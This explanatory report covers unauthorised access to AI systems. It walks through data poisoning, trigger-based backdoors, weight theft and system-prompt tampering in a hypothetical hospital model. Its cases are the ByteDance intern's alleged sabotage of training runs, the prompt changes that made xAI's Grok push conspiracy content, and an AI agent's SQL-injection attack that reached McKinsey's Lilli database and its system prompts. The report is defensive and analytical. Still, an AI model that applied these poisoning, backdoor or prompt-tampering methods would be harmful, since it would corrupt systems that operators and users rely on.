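# Unauthorised access to AI models and data: tampering, theft and the harm that follows

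## What is protected, from whom, and what weak governance means

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists largely of files: the data a model learned from, the program that trained it, the numbers training produced, and the instructions and records the model reads when people use it. Unauthorised access means someone reads, copies or changes one of these files without the owner's permission. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a public catalogue of more than 1,700 AI risks, lists the subject under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compared 65 published classifications of AI risk and found this category in 37% of them and unfair discrimination in 63%.

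### What a reader or a changer gains

An imaginary hospital trains a model to find tumours on chest scans. Its training data, the examples the model learns from, are 200,000 old scans, each labelled with a radiologist's verdict. The training code compares the model's prediction for each scan with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions more accurate. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. The hospital then adds a chatbot that doctors can ask about results. The chatbot has a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions written by the hospital, and it looks up patient records and treatment guidelines as it answers.

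An attacker who can read these things but not change them still gains a good deal. The scans, labels and patient records expose patients' diagnoses, and the scans and labels are also the raw material for a rival model. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), an early survey of such attacks, distinguished read access to training data, which helps an attacker mimic a model, from write access, which lets the attacker corrupt it. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and every restriction that the hospital put around the original. The thief can also search at leisure for scans that the model gets wrong, which makes other attacks easier. The US standards agency NIST (2025) likewise notes that an attacker who cannot change data or code may still need to see them to mount the stronger attacks. The system prompt is worth less, but it shows a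 reader which requests the hospital has forbidden, and the reader can then look for a wording that gets past the ban.

Some copying requires no access to the files. In distillation, a person sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, which copies the first model's abilities without taking its weights. In model inversion, an attacker probes a working model to reconstruct the data that trained it.

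Attackers can also change how a model behaves. Data poisoning does this by putting false or crafted examples into the training data. If someone relabels a few thousand tumour scans as healthy, the model will learn to miss tumours. A backdoor is a subtler change, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the attacker adds a small mark to the corner of some tumour scans, labels those scans healthy, and leaves the rest alone. The trained model does well on ordinary scans, so routine tests don't reveal the problem, but it classifies any scan with the mark as healthy. According to NIST, this attack normally requires control of both the training data and the scan later given to the model. An attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor, particularly where the owner has outsourced the training.

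Editing the weights directly can do the same damage without retraining. Editing the system prompt is even quicker, because one new sentence changes the answers that every doctor gets from then on. An attacker may not need access to the hospital's computers to attack through the records and guidelines. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on the security of healthcare AI, describes attackers who plant malicious content in outside web pages, documents or databases and wait for the target system to retrieve it.

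Security specialists say that confidentiality is lost when someone reads or copies something without permission, and integrity is lost when someone changes it without permission. A third property, availability, concerns whether the system works when people need it. The owner can often restore an altered file from a backup if somebody notices the alteration, but a backup can't undo the theft of a file.

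Unauthorised access can come from insiders or outsiders. Insiders are employees, interns or contractors who misuse access the organisation gave them. Outsiders may steal a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves identity to a computer system, and use it to log in. They may also mount a supply-chain attack, reaching the target through software or a supplier that it trusts. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of organisations that have suffered breaches, gives a rough idea of the proportions, though it covers breaches of every kind and most have nothing to do with AI. Phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks staff into giving up access, was the most common route at 16%, followed by compromised suppliers at 15%. Supplier breaches took longest to find and contain, at 267 days on average, followed by those involving malicious insiders at 260,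 and IBM attributes both delays to trust.

### The controls, and what happens without them

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that decide who may read, copy or change something. At the hospital, a radiologist might have permission to view scans and correct labels but not to open the weights, and an engineer might have the reverse. This division follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs. The training code, for example, has to log in to the scan archive with its own credential, which nobody types and people easily forget. Multifactor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough. An activity log records who opened or altered what, and when. It does not prevent intrusions, but without it the hospital cannot spot an intrusion or confidently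 undo one. Data governance is the wider set of rules for where data comes from, who may use or change it, how the organisation checks it and when it deletes it. Security standards grade some of these protections, and laws require some of them.

Weak governance means, concretely, that some of this is missing:

- Staff share accounts. If five engineers all log in to the training server as "admin", nobody can say which of them overwrote a file, and shutting out one who leaves means a new password for the other four.
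- Access is wider than the job. A summer intern who needs a thousand anonymised scans can open the whole archive and replace the weights.
- One person can change the model alone, because no colleague has to approve an edit to the training code or the system prompt before it takes effect.
- Nobody recorded where the data came from. When one batch of scans turns out to carry false labels, the hospital cannot find the other batches from the same source, or the versions of the model that learned from them.
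- There is no log, or there is one and nobody reads it.
- The model has no named owner. Radiology assumes that the computing department looks after it, the computing department assumes that the vendor does, and a warning sits unanswered.

None of these failings hurts anyone by itself. A missing control has to lead to access, the access to copying or change, and the copying or change to harm. Suppose the hospital requires no second approval for changes to labels. A contractor with a grievance logs in and marks 2,000 tumour scans as healthy. The next version of the model misses tumours, and a patient goes home untreated. This sequence can stop at any point. The contractor may never try it, a test on scans kept on a separate machine may reveal the drop in accuracy, or a radiologist may look at the patient's scan anyway. Evidence that one step happened therefore does not show that the next one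 followed. If the contractor instead copies the weights to a private account, the hospital loses money to a competitor, but no patient is worse off. The harm may be discrimination, a wrong decision, physical danger or loss to the owner.

This matters when distinguishing an incident from a demonstration. An incident happens to a real system without its owner's consent, while a demonstration is a test in which researchers show what could happen. Researchers who poison a model usually start by giving themselves access to the data, so their results cover only the last two links of the chain and don't show how easily a real attacker would get through the first two. In an incident, the access is certain, but the harm may be unknown or only alleged in a lawsuit. Writers on the subject do not always separate incidents from demonstrations. NIST, for example, lists among "well-known cases" autonomous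 vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes and stop signs that a model mistook for speed limit signs, but research teams staged these as demonstrations.

### How common the failings are

The most widely repeated figures come from IBM's 2025 report, which studied 600 organisations that had all suffered some kind of data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% (about 78) reported breaches of their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Another 8% did not know whether their breach had involved AI. Because the study included only organisations that had been breached, the 13% is not an estimate for organisations in general.

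Among those 78 or so, 15% (about a dozen organisations) reported data poisoning and 24% reported model inversion. As for consequences, 31% reported unauthorised access to sensitive data, 31% operational disruption and 29% a loss of data integrity. When IBM (2025) announced the report, it said that 60% of AI incidents led to compromised data, but the report's chart of impacts contains no 60%. The figures for unauthorised access and lost integrity add up to 60%, but organisations could give more than one answer, so adding them would count some organisations twice. Outsiders cannot check the cases, because the researchers collected no information that would identify an organisation.

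The announcement also claimed that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached". The 97% figure alone is not enough to show this. If 100 of 1,000 organisations suffer an AI breach, and 97 of those 100 lack access controls, we still need to know how many of the other 900 lack them too.

| | If 97% of the other 900 lack controls | If 50% of the other 900 lack controls |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations without controls | 970 | 547 |
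| Of these, AI breach | 97 (10%) | 97 (18%) |
| All organisations with controls | 30 | 453 |
| Of these, AI breach | 3 (10%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The headline figure is 97% in both columns. In the left-hand column, controls make no difference, because nearly every organisation lacks them and so nearly every victim does too. In the right-hand column, an organisation without controls is about 27 times as likely to suffer a breach as one with them.

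The 2026 edition partly supplies the number missing from the 2025 report. IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations, again all of which had suffered a breach, and more than 20% reported one that targeted AI models or applications. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full report, gives the exact share as 21% and adds that 92% of this group lacked proper AI access controls, which include multifactor authentication and role-based permissions. Across the whole sample, 40% applied any access controls to AI models and data.

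These are answers to different questions, so they cannot simply be combined. About 361 of the 602 organisations had no access controls. Treating the questions as the same would mean that 116 of those, or 32%, suffered an AI breach, against roughly 10 of the 241 that had some controls, or 4%. But an organisation that guards its model with a single password has some access controls and still lacks proper ones. If only 8% of the whole sample had proper controls, the difference would vanish. Hindsight may also affect the answers, because people whose model has just been breached are rather likely to decide that their controls were not proper. The association is plausible, and it would be strange if access controls did nothing, but these surveys do not measure how much they help.

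IBM pays for the survey, analyses the data and publishes the result, while the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews. As Emerging Europe points out, IBM also sells the identity, encryption and security automation products that the findings favour. That does not make the numbers false. But the sample is not random, and the researchers believe it leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes, which might make the failings look rarer than they are. Each edition also draws a fresh sample, so the rise from 13% to 21% does not track the same organisations over time.

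With those cautions, the two editions give rough figures for several of the failings. In 2025, 37% of the sample had a policy for governing AI, and 45% of those required strict approval before anyone deployed an AI system, or about one organisation in six overall. Only 30% reported robust validation of training data. In 2026, 32% had a finished policy, and 19% reported that their governance and security teams coordinated their work. The share that secured the accounts and keys that programs use in AI work was 46%, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The most common AI incidents in the 2026 study involved compromised applications, plug-ins and programming interfaces (the channels through which programs exchange data), which IBM lists at 27%, and wrongly configured cloud services, also at 27%. Both are weaknesses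 in the systems around a model, and any organisation with a website might have them.

DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) provides a non-commercial check for the United Kingdom. It surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses, whether or not they had suffered a breach. Some 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of those had any security practices for managing its risks. Some of those without such practices must have been only considering AI and had nothing yet to protect. The survey did not measure breaches of AI models, so it cannot supply the missing comparison either. It does show that IBM's sample is very different from the ordinary firm, since the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, while IBM reports an average of $4.99 million.

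The British figures on general security are better, and they depend heavily on business size. DSIT and the Home Office found that 73% of businesses restricted administrator rights to particular users, 47% used two-factor authentication somewhere, and 33% monitored what users did. Among large businesses, 96% restricted administrator rights and 90% used two-factor authentication. Fewer kept a list of their critical assets (70% of large businesses and 29% of businesses overall).

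## An intern alters training runs at ByteDance, 2024

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with his colleagues' model training. The intern, Tian Keyu, was a postgraduate student at Peking University who had worked since 2021 in the department that develops the company's commercial technology. Many details of the case have emerged since his dismissal, almost all of them from people with a stake in it.

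ByteDance gave its account in a disciplinary notice to all staff on 5 November 2024, quoted in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The company accused Tian of writing and altering code in June and July to attack a research project's training runs. It said he did this because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources, and that he had wasted some of them. Unnamed insiders told Phoenix that the company first left the matter to his university, but sued because he kept denying everything, blamed another intern and went to the police about the rumours.

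A Beijing district court accepted the case on 25 November. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*). Lawsuits between Chinese companies and their employees are common, but Mo and Goh, writing for Reuters, called a suit of this size against an intern unusual.

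The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $69,000) for breach of contract and refused the 8 million yuan and the apology that ByteDance had sought, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian also forfeited all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says that the 500,000 yuan equals three years of wages plus the company's legal costs, so it may already include the forfeited wages. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still open in mid-October 2026. No report of a final judgment or settlement had appeared by early December. The ruling supports the charge that Tian broke his contract, but it doesn't establish how much damage he did.

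### The rumours and the competing accounts

The case became public in October 2024, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted malicious code in a system of more than 8,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. The posts put the loss at 上千万美元 (upwards of ten million dollars), which English reports gave as anything from "up to $10 million" to "tens of millions". ByteDance replied on 19 October that the number of processors and the loss were both "seriously exaggerated", and that the intern had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models. Rogelberg (2024) reported this denial in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, but the article's headline gives the $10 million loss as a fact.

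In its reply, ByteDance gave no figure for its losses, but it later sued for about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought that sum consistent with direct losses such as wasted computing power. A company suing for damages has little reason to understate them, so the rumoured figure was probably far too high.

The argument started again in October 2026, after news that Tian's new company had raised nearly $30 million. Tian gave his account in a podcast on 12 October, and within 13 hours former colleagues published a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters contradicting it. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, presents both accounts, which differ from each other and from the company's notice on nearly every point.

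| | ByteDance's notice, 2024 | Tian, 2026 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in some ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Target | A research project's training runs | One other intern's programs | LlamaGen, an image project, and Goku, a video project |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A script, written with ChatGPT's help, that froze or stopped programs | Altered weights, altered training software and a hidden way back into the machines |
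| Motive | Discontent over resources | Stopping an intern who took others' processors and shut down their programs | Rivalry over processors, by implication |
| Harm | Wasted resources | Setbacks to that intern's experiments only | Months of failed runs and debugging |

Five former colleagues signed the statement, including lead authors from both projects. They were present at the time, and they include excerpts of code that they say came from Tian. But they are also the injured party, and outsiders cannot authenticate the excerpts. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网 published its comparison.

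Tian's account also has weaknesses. In 2024, according to company insiders, he denied the attack and said that another intern had done it. In 2026 he admitted interfering, called it a "vigilante act", and said that he had never denied his actions or blamed anyone else. Both sides now agree that he entered a colleague's programs without permission and stopped them, so an incident did occur. The altered weights and software and the hidden way in remain allegations.

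Tian is accused of insider sabotage, not of copying the company's models for a rival. The Chinese press calls the affair 投毒, "poisoning". Tian rejects that word, and it is misleading anyway, because none of the three accounts involves false examples in the training data.

### Why a shared training system is exposed

A research group usually trains its models on a cluster, a large set of machines that many people share. Users run the same installed software and keep their files on the same disks. This saves money and makes it easy to build on a colleague's work, but it also lets one altered file spoil the work of people who never opened it.

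Loading a model file can run code that an attacker has hidden in it. A training program regularly saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint so that it can resume after a crash. PyTorch, the free software most researchers use to train models, has traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle, a format of the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and the computer carries them out as it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that copies a password, for example, or opens a connection to another machine. The added instruction runs with the permissions of whoever loads the file, and the model may work perfectly afterwards. In mid-2024, PyTorch accepted all instructions by default. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default accepted only a limited set.

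Colleagues often load each other's checkpoints to compare results or continue a run. Tian's former colleagues allege that he used a checkpoint to plant a backdoor in the machines, according to *田柯宇“投毒”疑云*, in which the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) compares the accounts. They also describe an attack that needed no hidden instructions. LlamaGen relied on a separate language model to process its text, and Tian supplied that model's output. The statement alleges that in March he added random noise to the language model's weights while keeping their overall size the same. LlamaGen trained badly until its author downloaded a fresh copy of the weights, and nobody looked into the cause.

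That is less careless than it sounds, because large training runs fail frequently even without sabotage. 虎嗅网 cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, or about one every three hours. A run on 1,000 processors with the same failure rate per processor would stop about once every two days.

Goku seems to have been roughly that size at first, since the statement gives it about as many processors as Tian's own project, which had over a thousand. The former colleagues say its training initially broke down every day or two, which is unremarkable by Meta's standard, but later could not run for even two or three hours, a failure rate about 20 times Meta's. The comparison is rough because a new project has more early faults than Meta's main model, but a team that tracked failures per processor would have had reason to suspect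 something other than bad luck. Counting failures doesn't help when a run continues but the model learns badly. The cause could then be the data, the settings, a faulty chip or a poor idea, and ruling out each one takes another run.

### What a spoiled run costs

The cost in computing is the number of processors times the hours lost times the hourly price. As an illustration, with round numbers that are not ByteDance's, suppose that a run uses 1,000 processors at $2 an hour each:

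1,000 processors × 24 hours × $2 = $48,000 a day

The loss from sabotage depends on how soon someone notices. If the training program stops and the team saves a checkpoint every hour, the team loses half an hour of work on average, or $1,000, plus the time it takes to restart. If a hidden change makes the model learn badly and the team notices after two weeks, it may have to throw away all the work from that period, or $672,000.

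The size of the loss therefore depends on which account of the method is correct. At these prices, ByteDance's claim of $1.1 million equals about 23 days of wasted work on 1,000 processors. The rumoured loss would require all 8,000 processors to run for 26 days and produce nothing. Tian's version, a handful of stopped programs belonging to one intern, would have cost far less than either sum.

The formula leaves out salaries and lost time. The former colleagues say that in the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock, with handover meetings every morning and evening, and that some began to doubt their own competence.

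### What the usual controls would have stopped

Separate permissions for each project, and for each person within it, would have prevented what Tian admits, because he could have stopped only his own programs. They would also have stopped the other intern, who according to Tian used administrator rights to shut down other people's work. Software that enforced each person's share of the processors would have left the two interns much less to fight over. Tian's former colleagues allege that his scripts also used administrator rights, to replace installed software on shared machines. But permissions would not have protected LlamaGen from the altered weights, because its author was using material that Tian was supposed to provide.

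A rule that a second person must approve every code change might have caught that one. The statement reproduces what it presents as Tian's own March entry in the company's internal code repository, including the lines that add the noise. If the entry is genuine, colleagues could have read the evidence for months. But review covers only the code that people submit. Someone with administrator rights can change the copy of PyTorch already installed on a machine without any reviewer seeing it. To guard against this, a team can start each run from a fresh, approved copy of the software, or compare the contents of the installed files with one. Checking the files' dates isn't enough, because anyone with sufficient rights can reset them.

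Safe file formats solve a narrower problem. Safetensors, for example, stores the numbers and a short description of them, but no executable code. It would have blocked the alleged route in through a checkpoint. It would not have prevented the noise, because the format doesn't check whether the numbers are correct.

A digital signature is a short code that a publisher computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone can then use it to check who signed the file and whether even a single number has changed since. If LlamaGen's author had checked the weights against a signed original, the check would have revealed the alleged tampering in minutes. However, a signature cannot show that the signer was honest, and an insider may be entitled to sign.

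Another allegation in the statement illustrates this. Tian's own project was an image generator, and he put up a version of it every day for colleagues to test. They say they discovered after his dismissal that it was really PixArt, a model anyone can download. Tian's signature on that file would have been valid, so to detect the substitution the team needed a record tying the file to the training run that was supposed to have produced it.

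According to the former colleagues, a login record first pointed to Tian. On 30 July a team member found altered code on one machine, in the part of PyTorch that feeds data to the model. The record showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had been on it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the matter went no further for lack of other proof. The next day another colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal folder, and the security department took over. A log of file changes would have been more useful, because a login record shows who was on a machine but not what they did there. Such a log should be kept on a separate system, because otherwise an administrator can edit it.

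If the former colleagues' dates are right, the sabotage went on for nearly five months before anyone looked at the right record. They say it lasted that long because Tian belonged to the group that was looking for the fault. He heard each day what his colleagues suspected and, they allege, changed his code in response. They had opened the discussion to the whole team because they trusted one another, and it did not occur to them that someone in the meeting might be the cause.

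## Changed instructions: xAI's Grok in 2025 and McKinsey's Lilli in 2026

The alleged sabotage at ByteDance took months and needed someone who understood training software. A person may need only permission to edit the system prompt to change what a chatbot tells people. The operator's software sends this text to the model ahead of the user's message every time, so an edit in plain English takes effect at once, without retraining.

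Developers also train models to give these instructions priority over what users type. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, lists system prompts among the safeguards in its Risk Management Framework (2025). These prompts tell Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests and not to deceive users. Someone who can edit the prompt can therefore delete a safety measure as easily as add an opinion, and the model's training makes it likely to follow the edited version.

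The New York Times tested how the system prompt's wording affects Grok's answers. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions using the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok said it could not answer "without neutral statistics" under the prompt of 16 May 2025, but named the left under a July prompt that told it to be "politically incorrect". By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt does not control everything. xAI made these edits itself, but the same edits would have had the same effect if an intruder had made them.

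### Two changes that xAI disowned

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, people on Musk's social network X found a new line in the model's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He said that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said the employee had come from OpenAI, a competitor, and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

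VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, replied by asking whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. By Babuschkin's account, at least one person could, but he thought the system was "working as it should" because xAI let users read the prompt and they had caught the change.

Someone made the second change at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025, altering the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists one question about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another about a wrestling match, and notes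 that CNBC reproduced the behaviour. Another user had asked about a picture of a dog, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users complained that the answers were off the subject, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again.

Grok did not always present the theory as true. When asked to confirm a baseball player's salary, it called the theory "highly debated", which still implies far stronger evidence than exists. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted.

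Grok's own explanations conflicted. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported that some users received replies stating that its creators at xAI had instructed it to accept the theory. Its reply to CNBC stated that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. A model can repeat its prompt accurately or invent one, so these replies could not settle the matter.

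xAI gave its account late on 15 May, after ignoring reporters for more than a day. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. It promised three measures:

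- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and track every change to them, so that the public could comment.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A team would watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

xAI did not name the person, say what had happened to them, or explain how they got round the review. That the change was unauthorised therefore rests on the company's word. Musk had repeatedly promoted the same theory, which is a reason for suspicion but no proof that he or any manager ordered the edit.

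If both of xAI's explanations are true, the company had a review process by May, but staff could still bypass it. A rule that staff must ask a colleague first works only if they follow it. To enforce the rule, the software that loads the prompt has to reject any version without a recorded approval from a second person.

The replies gave the public misleading information, but nobody has measured how many people read or believed them. Unlike the Dutch tax authority's fraud list, they were not used to make official decisions about people. The altered prompt may also have affected Grok's replies about the Holocaust. On 15 May these cast doubt on whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews and suggested that someone might have manipulated the figure for political reasons. The prompt, as Grok repeated it to a user, called for scepticism towards mainstream narratives in general. The Decoder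 raised the possibility of a link, but xAI had not said at the time whether there was one. By 21 May Grok's answers on both subjects drew on mainstream academic sources.

### The July update, which xAI released itself

Less than two months later Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed its own update rather than an unauthorised change. It said the update, released at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, had unexpectedly brought a set of old instructions back into use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

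Engineers looked for the cause by testing Grok with parts of its instructions removed. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the lines that xAI blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI explained that in a thread full of hateful posts, Grok prioritised matching the thread over refusing.

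Access control could not have prevented this because, according to xAI, the people who updated Grok were authorised to do so. A second reviewer might not have helped either. The change was to code elsewhere in the system, and someone reviewing that code might not have seen the instructions that came with it. A reviewer who did see them might still have approved an instruction to match the tone of a conversation. Testing the complete chatbot on hostile threads before release would have exposed the problem. According to a copy of xAI's statement on the web page *Groks instructies*, the company afterwards deleted the instructions, simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the problem, and added new checks before release.

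xAI blamed the prompt rather than the model, but some observers doubted that a few stray lines were the whole explanation. PolitiFact noted that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. Willison at first suspected a line in them that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"* also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, the instructions set off the behaviour, but weak safety training made it possible.

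In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked xAI what it did to stop its models promoting hate speech and how it tested them before release. They wanted answers by 11 August.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

The monitoring team did poorly in the July episode, which was an early test of it. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but it didn't switch Grok off on X until about 3:13 PM, at least three hours later and 16 hours after the update. The replies about South Africa in May had stopped sooner.

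xAI had put Grok's prompts on GitHub in May as promised, but a gap in them emerged in July. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in their history, so anyone who had checked every published change would have missed the instructions that xAI blamed. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand. Willison called this "clearly not adequate" and recommended an automatic update whenever a new prompt went live.

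xAI did continue publishing for a while. On about 15 July it shared further changes to the prompts, including a line telling Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) described xAI's releases as regular and counted five sets of prompts. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems, so xAI was then doing better than most of its competitors.

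xAI seems to have stopped publishing its prompts soon afterwards. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that automatically tracks xAI's collection on GitHub, listed the last change as six months old. xAI more likely stopped publishing changes than left its prompts alone for half a year, because in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company that published its chatbots' system prompts. An automated tracker and a remark in a blog are thin evidence, but they are consistent with each other.

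Of xAI's promises, the one to make review compulsory is the hardest for outsiders to check. In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) says it manages access through least privilege, assigned roles and regular reviews, and monitors public comments on X for signs of trouble. xAI still counts system prompts as a safeguard, but the framework does not mention approval of changes to them or any commitment to publish them.

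Even a complete public record of the prompt might not have explained every change in Grok's behaviour. The Decoder reported tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. A company can also steer a model by further training, which does not change the prompt.

### How CodeWall got into Lilli

If xAI's account is correct, someone inside the company targeted Grok's prompt. A different weakness at the consulting firm McKinsey could have let an outsider rewrite the prompts of its internal AI system, Lilli. Launched in 2023, Lilli searches the firm's research, analyses documents and answers consultants' questions. More than 70% of the firm's workforce of over 43,000 used it, sending more than 500,000 prompts a month.

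The main account is *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall directed an AI agent to attack Lilli with no password or inside knowledge. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, web addresses where programs send particular kinds of request. Most required a login, but 22 did not, and one of those stored users' searches in a database.

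The agent got in by exploiting the way Lilli built its database commands. Suppose a search page sends the server a label, "search text", and a value, "steel prices". The server turns this into a command, usually written in a language called SQL, to store "steel prices" in the column called "search text". If the server pastes whatever it receives straight into the command, a visitor can send SQL instead of a search, and the database will run it. Attackers have used this technique, called SQL injection, since the 1990s.

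Programmers normally prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the value separately, so that the database never treats the value as a command. CodeWall says that Lilli did this for the values but pasted the labels straight into the command. Labels normally come from the page's own code, so programmers can easily forget that a visitor can rewrite them too. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the usual defence does not cover column names. The server has to check those against a list of permitted names.

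The database's error messages repeated the agent's labels, which showed that the labels were reaching the command. The agent learned a little more about how the command was built from each of fifteen attempts, until the database returned real data. CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in AI usage. He also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that a widely used free scanner failed to find it when CodeWall tried it.

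According to CodeWall, the database held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, records of 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall says an intruder could have rewritten these with one command to alter financial models or recommendations, remove restrictions, or make Lilli insert confidential information into documents that consultants would pass to clients.

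If CodeWall's description is right, the account that stores searches could also read people's chats and change the instructions of the whole system. Under least privilege, that account would have permission only to add searches, so a flaw in the search feature need not have exposed the chats or the instructions.

### What McKinsey confirmed and what remains in doubt

CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March and, according to its timeline, McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey said in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, that it fixed the problem within hours of confirming it. Its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

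McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability but none of CodeWall's numbers. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up* (Kiledjian, 2026), which relies only on public material, finds the method plausible and the scale unproven. CodeWall did not publish screenshots or the requests its agent sent. Kiledjian mainly objects that CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it read and what it copied. The agent may have retrieved many of the 46.5 million messages, or it may only have queried the database for their number.

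The total is believable. At 500,000 prompts a month with one reply to each, Lilli would accumulate 12 million messages a year, or about 30 million in two and a half years, and McKinsey's staff sent more than 500,000 prompts a month. But the existence of the messages doesn't show that anyone read them.

CodeWall and McKinsey could both be right, because CodeWall says that its agent read employees' search histories, while McKinsey's denial covers client information. A finding of "no evidence" also depends on the logs that the investigators had.

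CodeWall reports 95 configurations across 12 types of model, and lists them among the things that the agent found beyond the database. Elsewhere it says that the system prompts were in the database and that the agent could write to it. Commentators combined the two statements into the widely repeated figure of "95 writable system prompts". All 95 may have been open to change, but CodeWall does not explicitly say so, and it does not report changing any.

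Kiledjian also doubts the speed, because this kind of attack usually extracts data slowly, and thinks CodeWall went too far in claiming that an altered prompt "leaves no log trail". A database can record every change if its owner has turned on logging.

CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the story dramatic, and its article ends with an invitation to prospective customers. D'Angelo, who co-founded another AI security company, Promptfoo, agrees that the public record does not prove every number or step. But he thinks it supports the general outline, in which a familiar kind of web security failure happened to give access to an AI system.

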